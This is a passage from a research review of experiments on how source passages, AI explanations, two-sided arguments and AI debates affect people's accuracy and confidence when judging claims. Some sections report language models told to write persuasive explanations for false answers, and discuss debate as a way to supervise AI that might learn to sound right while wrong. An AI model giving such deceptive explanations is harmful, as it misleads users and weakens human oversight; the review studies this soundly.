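| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% | 4.2 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% | 2% | 4.2 |

The columns for wrong answers caught and right answers rejected are arithmetic from the reported averages. Accuracy counts the right answers people accepted and the wrong ones they rejected. Acceptance counts the right answers they accepted and the wrong ones they accepted. Subtracting acceptance from accuracy therefore leaves the wrong answers they rejected minus the wrong answers they accepted. Since 30% of the answers were wrong,

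share of wrong answers caught = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

Irons and colleagues show the catch rates in a chart without printing the values, but their test results are consistent with these estimates. People given explanations caught significantly fewer wrong answers than people given the full article (a difference of 1.18 standard deviations) or passages (1.78, in a comparison that the text mislabels). The estimated gaps of 33 and 40 points would match those effect sizes if individual catch rates had standard deviations of about 28 and 23 points. Those values are plausible because each person saw only four or five wrong answers, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 20 points.

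People with passages made about 17 errors per 100 answers, and about 11 of those errors were right answers that they rejected. Irons and colleagues speculate that people preferred to reject an answer when the passages had too little information to check it. The Bee Gees participant instead accepted a claim that the passages didn't support, so missing evidence can lead people either to accept or to reject an answer.

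People who saw three paragraphs were as confident as people who had the whole article (p = 0.60 across all three groups). They were also nearly as accurate, so they had reason to be nearly as confident even if they noticed that text was missing. If a rating of 1 means a guess and 5 means certainty, those with three paragraphs were overconfident by about 7 points and those with the full article by about 3. The accuracy differences behind those figures were not significant either (p = 0.08).

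Participants noticed when a question was harder. All three groups were less accurate and less confident when asked for lists or summaries, such as an article's main finding, than when asked for short answers, such as a location. On the harder questions, people given passages seemed less accurate than people given the full article, although the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08). There was no clear sign that their confidence fell further to match.

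Irons and colleagues averaged confidence over all judgments, so we can't tell from the 4.2 with passages whether people were less confident when they were wrong. They could have averaged 4.2 on both wrong and right judgments, or 2 on the wrong ones and about 4.6 on the right ones, which would be good discrimination between the two.

### When the evidence is one click away

Irons and colleagues dropped data from articles where a participant had barely opened the help, so their results describe people who looked at it. Warren and colleagues measured how often people look at the help they are given. Each of their 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, with a verdict and a certainty percentage from an AI that was correct on half of them. In every condition, participants could open two evidence documents with one click. One group also had an explanation of the verdict,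 another had an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third had no explanation.

The researchers first planned to ask participants whether each claim was true. But in trial sessions, people focused on the evidence and paid little attention to the AI. The final version asked participants whether they would use the AI's verdict or do more research, and gave them five minutes per claim.

Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. The share who opened both every time was 83% without an explanation and 55% to 57% with one, so explanations partly replaced reading.

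Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people given both passages and an explanation accepted a larger share of wrong verdicts, 57%, but they had to call each claim true or false, while participants here could ask for more research instead.

The type of explanation had no detectable effect on confidence, which averaged between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 in the three groups. People without explanations read more of the evidence and were no surer for it. An appendix splits the ratings by whether the AI's advice was right:

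| Help besides the evidence | Confidence when the advice was right (1–7) | Confidence when the advice was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of uncertainty | 5.80 | 5.76 |
| Explanation of verdict | 5.81 | 5.59 |
| No explanation | 5.86 | 5.70 |

On average, confidence was 0.14 points lower when the advice was wrong, a statistically significant (p = 0.014) but tiny difference. The certainty percentage beside the verdict made more difference, with confidence about 0.25 points lower when the AI reported low certainty.

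Most people with evidence in hand were not misled by the AI's wrong advice. They declined 64% of it and used 73% of the right advice, so their decisions were only a little worse when the AI was wrong, and their confidence should have been only a little lower. The small difference in average confidence therefore doesn't show that people were almost as sure when the AI misled them as when it helped. The averages for wrong advice also combine people who used it with people who declined it, and either group may have been much surer than the other. Someone who is very confident in the decision to do more research may also have no idea whether the claim is true.

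Because every participant had access to evidence, the experiment can't show how confident people would have been without it. The earlier *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* comes closer to showing this. According to Warren and colleagues' summary, people were more confident in their own answers when the AI listed sources, but they clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. Much of the added confidence may therefore have come from seeing that sources were listed.

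### When a search returns unreliable sources

In the experiments by Si and colleagues and by Irons and colleagues, all the text came from Wikipedia or the article in question. Someone checking a claim on the web also has to choose a query, and can get pages that repeat the falsehood.

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments, run between late 2019 and late 2021, on how searching online affects people's judgments of news. The researchers showed Americans popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication, and had professional fact-checkers rate the same articles. In the first experiment, encouraging people to search online made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to call a false or misleading article true, from a baseline of about 30%. In the fifth, which required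 people to search and tracked their search results with a browser plug-in, the increase was 10.7 points.

In the second experiment, people rated an article, searched, and rated it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to true. Of those who had wrongly called it true, only 5.8% changed to false or misleading. People who were undecided at first were also more likely to move to the wrong answer than the right one. The net effect was about the same when new participants judged the same articles several months later, when fact-checks could have appeared.

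In the plug-in data, belief in false articles rose among people for whom at least 10% of the Google results came from sites that a rating service considered unreliable. It did not rise among people whose results all came from highly rated sites. This suggests that unreliable results contributed to the rise, but it isn't proof, because people who get poor results may differ in other ways. For example, people with weaker digital skills more often searched by pasting in the article's headline or web address.

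Searching for an article's headline is a bad way to check whether the article is true. When people searched for a false article by its headline or URL, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches containing that phrase returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches containing "famine" without "engineered" never did, probably because reputable outlets don't use the phrase. The searcher then finds several pages that seem to agree but may just be copies of one another.

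Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth. In those two experiments, then, searching made people more likely to rate articles as true in general, and the increase was only slightly larger for true articles than for false ones. In the second experiment, the increase was 7.1 points for false articles and only about 2 for true ones, so searching made people worse at telling them apart.

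Aslett and colleagues also had people rate articles on a seven-point scale from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". In the first four experiments, searching raised ratings of false articles by 0.16 to 0.26 points on average, though the smallest rise was not significant. These ratings measure belief in the article, which differs from confidence in one's own judgment. The average combines people who already believed a false article, and so became more confident in a wrong judgment when their rating rose, with people who rightly doubted it and became less confident in a right one. The clearest evidence about confidence comes from people who started out undecided, many of whom went from admitting that they didn't know to giving a wrong answer.

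*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports the opposite effect. After watching misleading videos, 104 people searched the internet, and their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. These viewers were sceptical before they searched, which may have led them to use different queries. The topic alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because searching raised belief in the fourth experiment by Aslett and colleagues, which was also about COVID-19.

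### Whether passages inform or mainly reassure

People clearly learn from retrieved passages. Passages raised accuracy in Si and colleagues' experiment, and in Irons and colleagues' experiment, people with passages caught twice as many wrong answers as people with explanations. Some rise in confidence is therefore justified, even in judgments that turn out to be wrong.

Passages would mainly reassure people if they raised confidence even when the text didn't help. The finding that comes closest to showing this is that sources raised confidence when people didn't open them. Searching also increased belief in false articles, though that finding concerns unreliable pages. Si and colleagues found higher confidence with passages than with explanations, which would also count as evidence if it were better established. There is much stronger evidence that text from a trustworthy source informs the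 people who read it than that it merely reassures them. The risk of false reassurance seems greatest when people don't read the source or when the search returns bad ones.

A more direct test would use Si and colleagues' data to compare each person's confidence on claims with complete evidence to their confidence on claims with incomplete evidence. This would account for people who give high ratings to everything. But the 16 people with passages made only about 59 judgments on claims with incomplete evidence, fewer than four each, so the comparison could detect only a large drop in confidence. A new experiment could test this better by removing the deciding sentence from a random half of the passages and asking people how sure they are.

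## How AI explanations affect confidence

An AI explanation gives a verdict and the reasons for it. Users who know little about a subject can become more accurate just by adopting the verdict. The reasons tend to make users more confident, and in most experiments they do this whether the verdict is right or wrong. Explanations work much better when users can check the reasons against something in front of them.

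Si and colleagues had no group that saw only the AI's verdict, so we can't tell from their study what the explanations add. That evidence has to come from other experiments.

### What the reasons add to a bare verdict

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 master's students visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing and eight options for filling it. The students first answered alone and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer, followed by its explanation, and could revise their own answer and rating after each. In half of the session the explanation was a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, and in the other half it was a heatmap of the parts of the picture that had most influenced an image-recognition program.

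| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised the students' accuracy by about 13 percentage points but hardly changed their confidence. The explanation raised confidence by only a fifth of a point on the 1-to-5 scale (p = 0.010), with little change in accuracy. If 1 means 0% and 5 means 100%, the students were overconfident by about 30 percentage points on their own, 15 after the AI's answer and 21 after the explanation. If 1 instead means the chance of guessing correctly among eight options, each figure rises by about 4 points.

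No group rated its confidence a third time without seeing an explanation, so some of the rise may have come from students spending longer with the same answer. Cohen and colleagues also report these ratings for texts and heatmaps together, so it is unclear how much the texts contributed.

Confidence may have stayed flat at the second stage because the AI had just contradicted the student in every trial analysed, which would hold most people's confidence down. An appendix covers 206 trials in which the student's first answer differed from the AI's. The main results seem to come from the same trials, since the appendix figures work out at 50.0% accuracy after the AI's answer and 48.5% after the explanation. The AI was right in only 108 of these trials, although the researchers had told students that it was right about 76% of the time. After seeing the AI's answer, students switched from wrong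 to right in 70 trials and from right to wrong in about 43.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. With each question, they saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers randomly varied whether the answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Participants rated their confidence in their own answer from 1 to 7.

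| Shown with Theta's answer | Accepted it when right | Accepted it when wrong | Overall accuracy | Confidence, Theta right | Confidence, Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

An explanation on its own raised accuracy by 11 points when Theta was right and lowered it by about 5 when Theta was wrong. Averaging the two cases gives an overall gain of about 3 points. Average confidence rose more, by about 5 percentage points if a rating of 1 means a pure guess and about 10 if it means 0%. The explanations therefore made people somewhat more overconfident.

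With a more accurate AI, the extra confidence could be justified. If Theta had been right 95% of the time and people had reacted the same way, explanations would have raised accuracy by about 10 points and confidence by about 6 or 12, depending on the conversion. People might be no more overconfident on average, but they would still be more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

Explanations also made people less likely to write follow-up questions. When Theta gave only an answer, 71% of participants wrote one if the answer was right and 65% if it was wrong. When Theta also gave an explanation, about 28% did, whether the answer was right or wrong.

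Asking the AI for more information doesn't necessarily help, however. In a smaller study in the same paper, 16 people each answered three questions with ChatGPT, then went through them again, this time prompting it for things such as more detail, sources or reasons it might be wrong. Their confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases and fell in 8, but they changed their answer in only 3. Some said they felt surer because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times.

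### Whether people become surer of the right answers

Higher confidence would be useful if people had it mainly in right answers. Participants who saw Theta's explanations without sources thought the responses justified wrong answers about as well as right ones, rating the justifications 5.51 and 5.52 out of 7 on average.

Participants were also slightly more confident when Theta was wrong than when it was right, with or without an explanation. This is probably because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The ratings are grouped by whether Theta was right, not whether the participant was, so they don't exactly measure confidence in wrong answers. But 83% of participants who saw an explanation for a wrong answer accepted that answer, so their average confidence of 5.47 mostly describes people who were wrong.

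Steyvers and colleagues directly measured how well confidence discriminates between correct and incorrect answers, but they studied people's confidence in the AI's answers rather than in their own. Participants read a language model's explanations and estimated how likely its answers were to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which participants couldn't see.

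A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words, and these probabilities can serve as a measure of its confidence. For multiple-choice exam questions, Steyvers and colleagues used the probability the model gave to the letter of its chosen answer, compared with the other letters. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true".

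| Model and questions | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

The calibration gap is the difference in calibration error between people and the model, and the discrimination gap is the difference in AUC. The calibration gap was about 0.16 and 0.14 in the two multiple-choice cases but 0.02 for trivia. The discrimination gap was large in all three cases, from 0.14 to 0.19. GPT-3.5's confidence was higher for the right answer in about 75% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, while people's confidence was higher for the right answer in about 59%. The model's probabilities could help people decide which answers to doubt, but its explanations conveyed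 little of that information.

The choice of questions makes the calibration errors harder to interpret. Steyvers and colleagues wanted a roughly even spread of high and low model confidence, so they included many more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o mini answered 63% of the selected trivia questions correctly, compared with 85% of a larger sample. A participant who knew the 85% figure and gave it as their confidence on every question would have looked overconfident by 22 points. The AUC doesn't depend on the general level of confidence, so this objection doesn't apply to the discrimination gap.

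In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations for 179 other people. The model's answer to a question stayed the same, but some participants saw a long explanation, some a short one, and some only a sentence stating the answer and how sure the model was. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Each length came equally often with wording that sounded sure, somewhat sure or unsure. (Whether such wording helps people is a separate question.)

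Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer. The Bayes factor, which measures how many times better the data fit a real difference than no difference, was 25 for long versus short explanations and more than 100 for short explanations versus the single sentence.

Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with single-sentence ones, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence for no difference. Since the answers were the same at every length, the extra confidence with longer explanations could not reflect better answers.

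In both papers, the researchers told the language model which answer to explain. For Theta's wrong answers, they asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. A model that could revise its answer while explaining it might express doubt or identify its mistake, so these experiments may overstate how persuasive wrong explanations are in ordinary use.

### Explanations written to mislead

People can also tell an AI to argue for something false. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 1,192 people in the United States. Each rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), received feedback from an AI, and could then revise the rating. Half judged news headlines and half trivia. Some saw only "this is true" or "this is false", while others also saw a reason written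 by GPT-3, an early language model. About half of the feedback was wrong.

A wrong verdict alone raised people's belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32 (p = 0.009). On true headlines, deceptive explanations lowered belief more than wrong verdicts alone did. These estimates come from a regression with several interacting terms, so they are more reliable for the direction of the effects than for their size.

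Danry and colleagues measured how strongly people believed but did not ask them to rate their confidence separately. The averages, like those from Aslett and colleagues, therefore show that belief in a wrong verdict grew, but not how confident people were in their errors.

Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because people changed their ratings of headlines more after deceptive ones. They had not planned this comparison, and the difference may partly have a simpler cause. If people's first ratings already leaned towards the truth, honest feedback would mostly confirm them, and the ratings could move further in response to deceptive feedback.

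The paper's example from the trivia half of the experiment is also mislabelled. It treats the statement "an aeroplane's black box is black" as true and the explanation that the box is painted bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange, so the explanation is correct. The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), reports only the half that used headlines.

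Feeling knowledgeable about a topic didn't protect people. Participants who said they knew more about a headline's topic were somewhat more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation (p = 0.02), though this was one of many such tests. For GPT-3.5's answers, Steyvers and colleagues found no evidence of a real difference in AUC between participants who rated their own expertise on a topic above 50% (0.600) and the rest (0.579).

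### When readers can check the reasons

Explanations did much better in another experiment by Cohen and colleagues. Eighty students, in four groups of 20, each answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each question presents an argument and offers four answer options. All the students saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. One group saw only these answers, a second also saw ChatGPT-5's explanations, a third also saw explanations by human experts, and the fourth also saw the probability that ChatGPT-5 gave to each option.

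| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Accepted right AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| AI explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The AI's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 points compared with its answers alone. About 16 of those points came from students accepting more right answers, and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. Students who saw explanations were the only group to do better than ChatGPT-5, which scored 60%. An answer counted as corrected only if the student chose the right option, so the figures leave out students who noticed a mistake but picked another wrong option.

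The gain in accuracy is well supported (p < 0.001 against each of the other groups), but the gain in corrected errors is less certain. The paper prints identical test statistics for the two measures, which is probably a copying mistake. The percentages imply that each group corrected between 22 and 38 of 80 wrong answers. A simple test that treats those answers as independent gives a p-value of about 0.01 for AI explanations against the answer alone, but about 0.07 for differences among all four groups.

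The form of the explanations probably helped. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on each of the four options, describing the option and how it related to the argument. Students had the argument in front of them, so they could check each sentence against it without outside knowledge. Even when ChatGPT-5 chose the wrong option, its comment on the right one could help a student see why that option fitted. In this respect the text was more like a two-sided explanation than a defence of a single answer.

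An explanation of a factual claim is usually harder to check. If an AI supports its answer with a population figure for Brazil, a reader who doesn't know the figure has to look it up or accept it. Danry and colleagues describe an imagined case in which an AI blames vaccine production for the climate crisis and names two real manufacturing processes. There is no evidence that these processes cause significant emissions, but most readers couldn't tell that from the text.

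Readers can notice when an explanation contradicts itself, even without outside knowledge. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3% when it was consistent (p = 0.002).

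Most people still accepted an answer when its explanation contradicted it. The researchers report no significant difference in confidence between contradictory and consistent explanations. However, only three questions had contradictory explanations, and those questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

Faulty reasoning can make an AI explanation less persuasive. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines less when the reasons, even if true, would not have supported the verdict (p = 0.02). People can often check whether a reason supports a conclusion without special knowledge, though it takes some care.

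People can miss an AI's errors even when everything they need to check its answer is on the page. In a second experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 100 students solved visual puzzles alone or with one of four kinds of AI help. Accuracy was 24.6% alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with help, and no kind of help was significantly better than the AI's answer by itself. Students given text explanations accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. That was the lowest correction rate of the four, though the differences between them were not quite significant (p = 0.055).

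Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers find it hard to translate a verbal explanation back into shapes and positions. The explanations may also have been worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had trouble counting shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers had to include the counts in its instructions. They also asked it to explain only the best option, whereas ChatGPT-5 had commented on all four. The two experiments differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

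The students also differed from typical lay users in that they all had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and earned money for every right answer. They therefore had some training in careful reasoning and an incentive to use it. But the pay can't explain why explanations worked better for the logic questions than for the puzzles, because it was the same for both.

In the logic experiment, Cohen and colleagues asked students about trust but not about confidence. Students who saw AI explanations rated their trust 4.45 out of 5, even though they failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers. They may have been as sure of their remaining errors as people in the other experiments, or they may have had doubts they couldn't resolve.

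### Explanations compared with passages

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who had only an explanation were less confident than people who had source passages, but more confident than people who had no help. This is compatible with reasons raising confidence, because Si and colleagues compared a verdict with reasons to source passages or to no help, while Steyvers and colleagues and the Theta experiment compared verdicts with and without reasons. People could well be least sure with a bare verdict, surer with reasons, and surer still with sources.

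The confidence ratings in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* follow that order. Averaged over Theta's right and wrong answers, confidence was 4.74 with the answer alone, 5.37 with an explanation, 5.47 with sources and 5.72 with both. But explanations and sources differ by a tenth of a point, and the researchers report no test of that difference. When Theta was wrong, confidence was slightly higher with explanations than with sources. The sources were also links below a verdict, and people opened them only about a quarter of the time, whereas Si and colleagues showed passages without a verdict. Irons and colleagues also showed passages, and found no significant difference in confidence between passages and explanations.

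The explanations may account for part of the difference. Si and colleagues let ChatGPT reach its own verdict from the passages, so it could write that the evidence was thin or did not support the claim. Theta's explanations, like those in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, came from a model that researchers had told to defend a given answer. An explanation that mentions gaps in the evidence would give readers a reason to be less sure, whether or not its verdict was right.

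## How arguments on both sides affect confidence

When an explanation supports only one verdict, readers have to think of the objections themselves. An opposing argument can supply those objections and helps people notice when an AI is wrong, but it can also make them doubt an AI that is right. People who stay wrong may still end up more confident than they began. In two recent experiments, debates between two AIs made people more accurate, but the advantage over a single AI adviser depends heavily on how often that adviser is right.

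### Three formats

A two-sided explanation contains a text for each side but no rebuttals. In a debate, two AIs (or two people) defend opposite answers over several rounds and can rebut each other. Some experiments also let the participant question them. In a "consultancy", a single adviser defends an answer that the researchers choose at random, so the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debate and consultancy both come from research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

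Unlike an ordinary explanation, these formats give the reader no informative verdict. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims in the experiment by Si and colleagues. If it is equally accurate on true and false claims, its verdict alone should multiply a reader's odds in favor of that verdict by 0.78/0.22, or about 3.5. A verdict from an adviser assigned a side at random should leave those odds unchanged, and a two-sided explanation has no verdict. In both formats the reader can judge only by the quality of the reasons, so if the AI argues equally well for either side, a calibrated reader will end up near 50% confidence. Such a reader would be less accurate than someone who followed ChatGPT, but would make few confident errors.

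### Two arguments without a verdict

Two-sided explanations improved accuracy when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong (56%, versus 35% with ordinary explanations) but reduced it when the ordinary explanation was right (73% versus 87%). Si and colleagues report p-values of 0.009 and 0.008 for these differences, but neither difference would remain significant after correction for nine tests.

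The 56% is also close to the 49% that people achieved with no evidence, so on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, adding the second argument mostly brought people back to guessing.

These figures, weighted by how often ChatGPT was right, give an overall accuracy of about 69% for two-sided explanations, compared with 73% for passages and 74% for ordinary explanations. Per 100 claims, the opposing argument prevented four to five errors where ChatGPT was wrong and added about 11 where it was right. If people reacted the same way, the two effects would cancel out for an AI that was right 60% of the time, and two-sided explanations would lower accuracy for any AI that was right more often.

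A false claim about Joe Torre shows why readers went wrong. The claim was that he managed the New York Yankees to four World Series championships and ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager, but he actually ranks fifth. ChatGPT gave the right rank when arguing against the claim and repeated the false one when arguing for it, citing Wikipedia both times. A reader who doesn't follow baseball can't tell from two equally confident paragraphs which rank is right. The disagreement does show which fact to look up, but participants in this group had no passages to check.

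Participants' written reasons suggest that they often judged the arguments as pieces of writing. In 41.8% of cases, they decided based on which side was stronger. One person thought the supporting text was "trying too hard". In another 26.9%, both texts supported the same answer, and people accepted it. For example, one false claim mentioned "the only verified original sled prop" from the film *Citizen Kane*, but even according to the text supporting the claim, there was more than one sled.

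These slips helped readers because they revealed the answer ChatGPT would have given on its own. A model better at arguing for a false answer would give fewer such clues.

People given ordinary or two-sided explanations were less confident than people given passages, but the paper gives no figures comparing the two kinds of explanation.

### Two arguments and the AI's own answer

People can see arguments for both sides and still get the AI's verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. All participants could question an AI assistant freely and get its answer with one click. They knew it was usually right. When the researchers had asked it directly beforehand, it had answered three of each person's four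 questions correctly. Half the participants first read an AI-written argument for each answer.

The arguments made people more accurate when the assistant's answer was wrong (p < 0.001), without a comparable drop in accuracy when it was right. However, this analysis was unplanned, and the overall difference in accuracy (73% with the arguments, 69% without) was not significant. Neither group was more accurate than the assistant itself (75%).

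The arguments also made people's probability estimates less accurate. The Brier score was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them (p = 0.006). These scores are probably on a different scale from the one used so far. To score 0.376 on the usual scale, a group that is right 73% of the time would have to be, for example, certain of every wrong answer and only about 62% confident in its right ones. Some researchers add up the squared errors for both answers, which doubles the score. If that was done here, the usual scores would be 0.188 and 0.165, both better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

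Recchia and colleagues suggest that the group without arguments scored better because it trusted an assistant that was usually right, but that can't be the whole explanation. People's odds on the assistant's answer grew about threefold with the arguments and fivefold without them. From the overall starting average of 53%, this would raise their confidence in that answer to about 77% and 85%. The assistant was right 75% of the time, so if everyone had been near these averages, the group with arguments would have scored slightly better. The arguments may have pushed some people strongly towards wrong answers, but the published averages don't show whether this happened.

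### Debates about COVID-19 claims

In a debate, each side can point out the other's mistakes, which the two Joe Torre paragraphs could not do. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States. Half had mainstream views on COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. One of the claims they judged was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

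The language model GPT-4o played both the debaters and the single adviser. It could cite reliable web pages and misinformation, depending on the side it had to defend. Participants judged the claim and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then went through three rounds in which they could ask questions, and judged the claim again. Each format had 448 sessions.

| | Debate, before | Debate, after | Single adviser, before | Single adviser, after |
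|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Brier score | 0.272 | 0.231 | 0.266 | 0.335 |
| Score for always stating the group's accuracy | 0.233 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.240 |
| Difference between the two scores | 0.039 | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.095 |

Answering 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25. Participants scored worse than that after talking to the single adviser and slightly better after a debate.

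The last two rows give calculated values for the uncertainty term of the Brier score and for reliability minus resolution. Debate improved the total score by 0.041. A little over half of that (0.023) came from people being right more often, and the rest from confidence that fitted their accuracy better. The single adviser worsened the score by 0.069, of which only 0.003 came from lower accuracy and the rest from confidence that fitted accuracy less well.

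The remaining 0.018 gain from debate could come from better calibration, better discrimination, or both, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. Even after a debate, participants would have scored better by saying "70%" every time.

The confidence scale causes some of the error, because many people gave numbers below 50% when they were unsure. The reported rates imply that people who began at 40% or below were right in 44 of 85 sessions, about as often as if they had guessed. If they later moved up to 50%, their Brier score would improve even though they had learned nothing. This effect can't explain why the formats differed, since it would have helped people with a single adviser too.

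Among participants with mainstream views who were wrong before and after the session, confidence rose by 20.0 points with the single adviser and 9.9 points with a debate (p < 0.05). Hearing the other side halved the increase but didn't prevent it, even though one AI in the debate argued for the correct answer for three rounds. In both formats, people were overconfident overall, most of all when they stated confidence above 80%.

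Debate also made people with mainstream views less likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. They did so in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with the single adviser. Among sceptics, how often people switched did not differ significantly between the two formats.

### Whether the single adviser is a fair comparison

Most people who ask an AI about a claim don't get an adviser that is wrong half the time. Rahman and colleagues report participants' accuracy separately by whether the adviser agreed with the participant and whether it was right. Combined, these figures give an accuracy of about 84% when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. Accuracy was nearly the same with ordinary explanations in the 2023 experiment.

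If an adviser is right with probability a, and people react in the same way, then

accuracy = 0.84a + 0.37(1 − a)

People with a single adviser would match the 70.1% accuracy of the debate sessions if the adviser were right about 70% of the time. If the adviser were right 78% of the time, people's accuracy would be about 74%, and if it were right 95% of the time, about 82%. Debate would then produce less accurate judgments than a single adviser, unless better models also improved the debates.

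The same objection applies to the Brier score of 0.335. With a better adviser, people would make fewer errors, and more of their confidence would be justified. The experiment doesn't show whether debate would still give the better score. The result from Recchia and colleagues, whose assistant was right three times out of four, is a reason to doubt that it would, although their participants saw two static arguments rather than a debate.

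In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) assign the single adviser a side at random to represent a worst case. They worry that if developers train AI on the approval of people who can't tell true answers from false ones, the AI will learn to sound right even when it is wrong. The comparison shows how people cope with an adviser that misleads them on purpose, so it is more relevant to that problem than to someone checking a claim with an assistant that is usually right.

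The order of the sessions is another weakness. Rahman and colleagues ran all the single-adviser sessions first, then invited back 51 of the 68 participants for the debates, choosing those who had engaged most thoughtfully. These people had also had practice by then. The "before" columns show that they weren't noticeably better at judging claims before the debates began, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. Some of the apparent benefit of debate could therefore come from this selection and practice.

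Sessions took about 11 minutes in both formats, so longer reading can't explain why debate did better. But that is several times as long as people spent with explanations or passages in the 2023 experiment, and few people would spend 11 minutes checking a claim they were just curious about.

### Skilled human debaters

The experiment by Michael and colleagues came first and used human debaters as well as AI ones. Nineteen people, mostly students from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Each question was about a science-fiction story that only the debaters could read. They could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. After every round, judges estimated the probability that each answer was correct and decided whether to continue the debate.

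| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 |
| People | Single adviser | 96 | 74% | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | Single adviser | 76 | 80% | 0.17 |

Human debates led to more accurate judgments (p = 0.04) and a lower calibration error than a single human adviser did. Below 90% confidence, judges of human debates tended to be underconfident, while judges with a single human adviser tended to be overconfident. Part of the gap in calibration error may be due to sample size, because chance makes the measure larger in small samples and the human debates were the largest group.

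With GPT-4, debate made no detectable difference to judges' accuracy. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 alone argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its arguments for wrong answers were clumsy enough for judges to recognize. Human advisers arguing for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. Debate seems to help most when the people or models arguing are good enough to mislead judges on their own, and the later results with GPT-4o fit that pattern.

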